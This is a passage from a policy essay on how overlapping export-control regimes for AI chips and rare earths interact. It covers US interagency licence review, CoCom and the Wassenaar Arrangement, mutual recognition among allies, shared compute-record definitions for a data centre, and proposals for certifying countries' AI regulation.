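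Camba's historical evidence is less convincing. He argues that such pressure soon weakens, citing Japan, which found other suppliers after a dispute with China in 2010. But Chinese restrictions disrupted Japan's rare earth supplies again in 2026. Japan had spent fifteen years reducing its dependence but had not ended it, and Camba himself expects heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium to be slow to replace.

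He also argues that Chinese purchases of American chips fund the next generation of chips and so keep China dependent. That argument has weakened since he made it in January 2026. H200 sales under the new licences brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, so customers elsewhere now pay for almost all of its research.

The two chokepoints may weaken considerably at around the same time. Camba expects new refineries in allied countries to reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s if they open as planned, and Epoch AI expects Chinese lithography to arrive after 2030. The American chokepoint probably lasts longer, because refineries are easier to build than EUV machines. But China's can do damage sooner, because carmakers hold at most about a year's stock of magnets, and often less, while a Chinese data centre can keep using the chips it already has.

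### Why sharing a lever wears it out faster

If only one authority uses a lever, it bears all the damage when repeated use weakens the lever, so it has a reason to use it sparingly. When several regimes share the lever, each gets the full benefit of using it but bears only part of the damage. This is the overuse of a commons, whereas Buchanan and Yoon's half-empty car park is an example of underuse.

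Suppose four regimes rely on a country's need for foreign chips. One of them can gain 10 by cutting off supplies, but this speeds up the country's search for substitutes, which costs each regime 3 in future influence. The regime that acts comes out 7 ahead, while the four together lose 2. If all four reason this way and each acts once, they end up 8 worse off in total than if none had acted. (These numbers are invented too.)

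When one regime uses chip controls, other regimes may lose the most. If China's design-software companies succeed, BIS will have less power over Chinese chip design, and so will a future safety treaty that relies on the same few suppliers. The American negotiators who used design software as leverage in 2025 had no reason to consider either loss, and the treaty's supporters were not at the talks.

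Staff time is easier to use up than technological dependence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) both licenses chips and investigates imports for tariffs, and it has lost officials who oversaw each kind of work. A tariff investigation into steel can therefore delay an otherwise unrelated chip licence for Japan.

China's regulatory regimes can weaken one another as well. SAMR obtained supply promises from Nvidia and Synopsys because both wanted its approval and access to Chinese customers. But China's limits on H200 purchases have since helped shrink Nvidia's business there, and Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to October 2026 included no revenue from Chinese data-centre computing. The company now has less to lose if it refuses SAMR's next condition.

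## How can regulators that share a lever avoid undermining each other?

A regulator is less likely to damage a shared lever if it has to consult the other regulators before acting. Inside one government, a president can order departments to consult each other and can settle the disputes they can't resolve. Allies have to negotiate such arrangements, and rivals can do little more than exchange promises that either side can withdraw.

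### Joint licence review

The United States already has a system for coordinating agencies that share control over exports. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the regulation on processing export licences, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review any application BIS receives. Defense mainly considers national security and regional stability, Energy considers nuclear proliferation, and State covers a longer list that includes terrorism and sanctions. If the agencies disagree, the application moves up through a series of committees.

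| Step | Who decides | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 |
| Recommendations | Each department | 30 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | 14 |
| Appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 |
| Appeal | Head of a dissenting department | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 |
| Appeal to the president | Head of a dissenting department | 5 |

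The steps add up to 90 days, the legal limit for deciding an application or sending it to the president. No department has a veto. A department that wants to refuse a licence must, within 30 days, cite the law and the regulation that justify refusal. Otherwise, BIS treats it as having no objection.

The Operating Committee's chair, who comes from Commerce, decides most cases alone. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that the executive order behind the system gives no reason for this, but that the committee's members are civil servants who apply existing rules. Under a March 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, *H.R. 7962*, the committee would decide by majority vote and the chair would decide only the cases that remained unresolved, according to a summary by congress.wiki.

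Voting rules can also favour caution. The same four departments keep a list of trusted foreign buyers, who don't need a licence for each shipment. Adding a buyer takes a unanimous vote but removing one takes only a majority, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748—End-User Review Committee Procedures*.

Joint review has worked less well than the rules suggest. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the other departments lacked ready access to BIS's information on buyers. Some of their officials recommended refusing a licence only to trigger the dispute process, because BIS shares more information at that stage. Defense also said BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences without consulting it. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases, and said the conditions were redundant or didn't apply to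 the transaction. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations to share more information and consult before changing conditions.

Companies' main objection is delay. Two-thirds of companies in the US-China Business Council's survey had waited at least three months for a licence. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average of 62 days for 2025. Both figures can be true because the average includes easy cases and the 90-day clock stops while an applicant answers questions or officials check a buyer.

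Joint review probably isn't the main cause of the recent slowdown. Its basic rules date from the mid-1990s, but the average time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 60 in 2024. The companies also blame BIS more than the other agencies. Only 30% thought BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines, while 47% thought the other agencies followed theirs.

BIS can also skip joint review. S&P Global reported that its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letter restricting Anthropic's models had not gone through interagency review. He said "is informed" letters don't need formal approval from the other departments. Requiring BIS to consult them within, say, two weeks of sending such a letter would still let it act quickly but stop a temporary measure from becoming a permanent way around the rules.

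### One aim per control

A government could require officials to state one primary aim for each control. American law already comes close, because the control list gives reasons for controlling each item, such as national security or nuclear proliferation. A stated aim gives officials a test for when to end the control. For example, if they restrict a chip to slow a rival's military, a better trade deal on soybeans isn't a reason to lift the restriction.

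Officials can meet a duty to name a control's aim by choosing a very broad one. "National security" has justified both the restrictions on AI chips and the tariff on the H200. The duty would therefore need to require a specific aim, such as "keep chips above this speed from military users", and a later report on whether the control had achieved it. Some controls also have two genuine aims, and requiring officials to name only one might just lead them to hide the other.

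CSIS wants the United States to stop using security controls as leverage in trade talks, but it oversimplifies the history when it argues that governments never treated export controls as bargaining chips. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War controls, describe State Department officials who favoured easing technology controls to get Soviet agreement on arms control. American companies complained of "light switch" diplomacy because they couldn't plan around controls that went on and off with the political mood.

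But the current mixing of trade and security has hindered security measures. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration held back new controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the trade truce. As of July 2026, BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

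A strict separation would also rule out some useful bargains. BIS says that recent US trade agreements with several countries require them to align with American export controls and cooperate on enforcement. Using a trade concession to get an ally to adopt a lasting control does less damage than dropping a control to win a trade concession. A workable rule might allow the first bargain and forbid the second, but it would be hard to apply to China, which can stop rare earth exports whether or not American negotiators agree to discuss chips.

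### What CoCom's history shows

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies set export controls jointly through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal agreement rather than a treaty. CoCom began in 1949 and included the United States, Japan and most NATO countries. Members met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of technology to keep from the Soviet bloc, and their decisions applied to all of them at once.

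CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its lists were fairly narrow. But members could ask for exceptions, and in the 1970s these grew to thousands a year. The United States asked for many of them itself, which encouraged others to do the same.

The best-known violation came to light in 1987. Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had at first refused, but then learned that French companies were selling similar equipment. France's weak enforcement made Japan's compliance seem pointless, and Toshiba went ahead with the sale.

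It is hard to say how much CoCom achieved. The official who ran the Pentagon's export control effort estimated in 1978 that controls on Soviet electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years, though he had a stake in that conclusion. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno think the controls mattered less than the Soviet economy's inability to absorb new technology, a weakness that is much less pronounced in China.

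CoCom also struggled with using one lever for several aims. Its members had agreed to deny the Soviet Union military technology, but Washington also wanted to use the controls to punish Soviet conduct. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States restricted equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline and applied its rules to European companies. European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts.

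Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the United States shouldn't create a new CoCom. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10% of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A formal anti-China body would make these governments choose sides, and some might refuse to join. This is a convincing argument against a formal body with a named target, but they also show what allies lose by acting separately. After Washington announced its recent controls, Chinese companies had time to stockpile machines and chips before other governments followed. Allies could announce controls on the same day without creating a new organisation.

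### Wassenaar and the group without Russia

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China. It keeps a common list of military and dual-use goods, but each member decides whom to supply. EUV lithography machines are on the list, but the listing doesn't oblige the Netherlands to refuse a Chinese order.

Changes require every member's consent. According to CSIS, a new or revised control takes three years on average, by which time a leading chip would be old. Russia has also blocked new dual-use entries since 2022, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. Mariani writes in *Export Controls Beyond Security* that Russia has reportedly used the members' information-sharing system to gather intelligence.

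The Wassenaar Arrangement still has some use. Its December 2025 statement described updated guidance on how companies should check their own exports, and briefings for countries outside the group. Members can do this work without agreeing about any particular rival.

Western members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have adopted new controls without Russia, in a group known as "Wassenaar Minus One". They agree on technical descriptions, which each country then adopts under its own law. In September 2024 BIS introduced a licence exception that lets companies send certain items to countries with equivalent controls (Covington, 2024). CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counts eleven countries that had adopted or announced such controls, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. The exception covers 24 technologies, including some for quantum computing and chips, though not every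 country qualifies for all of them.

Under mutual recognition, one government accepts another's licensing as good enough. This rewards allies for joining, whereas the MATCH Act would threaten those that don't. It also removes some duplicate licences, which should free officials to look at riskier sales.

According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, in November 2025 the EU for the first time added items to its common control list that the older international groups hadn't agreed on. The UK adopted similar entries a month later. So a small group can write common definitions in much less than three years once its members want the same thing.

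The main weakness is that goods can leave through whichever member checks least carefully. Older export control groups try to prevent this with a "no undercut" policy, under which members avoid approving a sale that another member has refused. The policy would do little about a supplier outside the group, and BIS admits that its allies' controls on chipmaking equipment, where agreement would matter most, still differ from its own.

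The US State Department launched a broader coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore among the first members. It promotes cooperation on AI supply chains, from minerals to computing, but its founding declaration doesn't create a common licensing system. The coalition may help governments plan investments together, which is easier than agreeing on who should be denied a license.

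### Ground rules between rivals

The United States and China won't recognise each other's licences soon, but they could agree on how each uses its controls. CSIS proposes talks on how goods get onto a control list, how companies get onto and off a blacklist, how officials check a buyer's use of goods, and how far each country's rules reach abroad.

Extraterritorial reach may be the easiest of these because the two systems are so similar. Each country has a rule for foreign-made goods and a 50% ownership rule, and each would benefit if the other narrowed its rules. The 2025 truce, in which both governments agreed to suspend their ownership rules for a year, is a modest precedent.

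BIS and China could also trade concessions on end-use checks. BIS completed 1,840 of them in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, but only 54 took place before shipment. If a host government refuses to allow a check, BIS regulations let the agency count that refusal against the buyer. China could agree to arrange visits by a fixed deadline, and in return BIS could give Chinese companies a clear way off its blacklist if they pass. Chinese officials would want the same access to inspect American buyers of rare earths, which might make US officials uncomfortable.

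Predictability can make a restriction less effective. If the two governments promised each other 60 days' warning before imposing one, buyers would use that time to stockpile. Notice would be safer for procedural changes, such as new paperwork or a wider ownership rule, than for a ban on a particular machine.

No court could enforce any of this. Each side would keep to the rules only while it expected to lose more from the other's response than it gained by breaking them. That expectation has been enough to keep the truce in place for a year, but neither government has faced a serious security crisis in that time.

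### One data centre under three sets of rules

Common definitions would help even where governments disagree about policy. Suppose a Malaysian company has 4,000 Nvidia H200s in Johor. A Chinese developer rents 1,000 of them, and a French developer uses the other 3,000 to train a model for the European market. The company also wants to sell 200 chips to a buyer in Singapore once the Chinese contract ends.

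Under the November 2026 rule, the company needs an American licence because 1,000 H200s put the Chinese developer over the limit on total processing performance (TPP). The sale to Singapore needs both a Malaysian permit and an American licence. The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the French developer, who needs the company's records to calculate training compute. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, 3,000 H200s reach 10²⁵ operations in about 97 days.

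These rules measure different things. TPP is a speed, the EU threshold is an amount of computation, and the Malaysian permit depends on what kind of chip crosses the border. The company must currently keep separate records for each rule. With common definitions, it could keep one record per chip, listing its identifier, its certified speed at each bit length, its location, who rents it, and for how many hours.

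| Rule | What the company works out now | What it would take from the common record |
|---|---|---|
| US remote access | Combined TPP rented to Chinese and other restricted customers | Speeds and renters |
| Malaysian export permit | Whether a chip counts as a high-performance AI chip, and where it is going | Chip type, identifier and location |
| EU training threshold | Total operations, for the French developer | Speeds, hours and the share of peak speed achieved |

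The company would save a lot of clerical work, and each authority could check the company's figures more easily. But the company would still need the same permissions. If BIS refused a licence for the Chinese customer, a common definition of TPP wouldn't help, and Malaysian law would still allow the rental.

When regulators share a definition, a mistake in it also affects all of them. If the record used the H200's advertised speed, which counts operations on zeros that the chip skips, instead of its dense speed, the company would seem to cross the American limit with 379 chips rather than 758, and the French model would seem to reach the EU threshold in 49 days rather than 97. Separate calculations by each regulator would have revealed the error.

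### Who may see the record?

Letting regulators see the common record would make it much more useful, but also much more dangerous to the company's customers. The French developer doesn't want American officials to know how long it trained its model. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) recommend exploring a registry of who owns AI chips, but also warn that states might use international monitoring to obtain AI companies' secrets.

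One safeguard is to give each authority only the information it needs. BIS would see the total TPP rented to restricted customers, Malaysian customs would see which chips are due to leave the country, and the French developer would receive its own operation count to pass on to Brussels. The law could also forbid reuse of the data, so that a safety regulator couldn't give it to a tax office or a trade negotiator.

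Limits on reusing registry data would sometimes protect a lawbreaker. A safety inspector who noticed 500 missing chips might be unable to tell the customs service. An exception for serious crimes, with a judge's approval, would reduce this problem. Removing the limits altogether would probably do more harm than keeping them. Owners who expected the registry to lead to export penalties would have a reason to leave chips out of it, and a safety regulator needs to know about nearly all chips.

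GAO's findings suggest that building such a system will be slow. The four American departments still keep licence information in several systems that don't connect properly, even though they work for the same president and have staff with security clearances. Sharing that information among three governments would be considerably harder.

### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues go further than mutual recognition and propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify countries, rather than companies or AI projects. To qualify, a country would need suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them. Its own regulators would deal with AI developers, so international inspectors wouldn't need to see much of the developers' technology.

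Certification would matter because members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and would refuse to export specialised chips to them. Chip exports would then depend on how a country regulates AI as well as on its relationship with Washington.

Civil aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits governments, but it doesn't license pilots. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if that country doesn't meet the standards, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if the licences meet the standards. The proposal also draws on international shipping rules and on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

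Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave the burden to others. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring members to enforce the trade restrictions to keep their own certification. Ending enforcement would then take political effort.

They acknowledge that such a system could unravel. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five countries belong, complying costs each of them 10, and trade with each other member is worth 3. A member that left would lose 12 in trade, so all five stay. If one leaves anyway after an election, each remaining member would lose only 9 by leaving, so it does better to leave too. A large market such as the United States or the EU could start such a collapse by itself.

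Governments also broadly agree on what a safe aircraft is, and crashes quickly show when a standard is too weak, but there is no comparable agreement on how to test an advanced AI model. Trager and colleagues propose that certification begin only once there is enough consensus on minimum standards.

Certification also might not earn a country any chips. The proposal treats it as probably necessary for export but not sufficient, since geopolitics would also matter. Even if China passed every safety audit, the United States could still refuse to sell it the best chips, so China would have little reason to submit to the audits. The system seems more promising for countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, which the United States worries about mainly because chips could be diverted.

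One government can run a cruder version alone. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the rule's replacement should keep some form of tiers. It preferred tiers to separate deals with each government, which would turn chip exports into leverage in wider negotiations. But a government that assigns the tiers alone can move a country between them for reasons unrelated to how well that country controls its chips.

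### Several layers of control

Chatham House expects people to get round any single control, so it recommends three layers. Governments would set compute thresholds for training powerful models, limit which queries people can run on finished models and at what scale, and verify who uses frontier systems through the cloud.

If officials could stop a dangerous use of a model directly, they would have less need to block chip exports to an entire country. The government could then reserve its strongest supply chain controls for cases where nothing else works.

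However, the three layers would often depend on the same cloud company to count the training compute, restrict the queries and check the customer's identity. If the company lied, or if a customer deceived it about who was renting, all three could fail together. A developer with its own smuggled chips would avoid the cloud company entirely. Layers that used evidence from different stages, such as factory records, customs data and electricity use, would be harder to defeat with one trick.

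Chatham House also warns that if countries act alone, each layer becomes a national regime with gaps between jurisdictions. It wants allies to share a structure in which no single actor controls every layer, partly because American policy has been so unpredictable. Common definitions with separate enforcement would partly meet both aims. A European regulator could apply the same threshold as an American one and keep applying it if American policy changed.

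### Which overlaps to keep

Coordination can go too far. If the other departments had left licensing to BIS, the missing licence conditions might never have been discovered. Defense officials noticed that the conditions had gone when they looked up earlier licences as precedents for new applications they were reviewing. Redundancy theory predicts that a second reviewer will catch this kind of error.

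A second review is most worthwhile when a mistake is hard to reverse and the reviewer has its own information. If 100,000 advanced chips were shipped to the wrong buyer, they probably couldn't be recovered, and a customs officer in Malaysia could learn things by inspecting the crates that aren't in the paperwork. A late form or a small price change doesn't justify review by four departments, and the American system already lets departments waive their review of some types of application.

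Overlap also protects against a change of leadership. An ally with its own control list and officials can keep refusing a sale after Washington approves it, or approve one that Washington wants to block for commercial reasons. Mutual recognition should therefore let each government reconsider a licence if it has new evidence.

None of this justifies making the company in Johor write three reports from the same log, since any error in the log would be repeated in all three.
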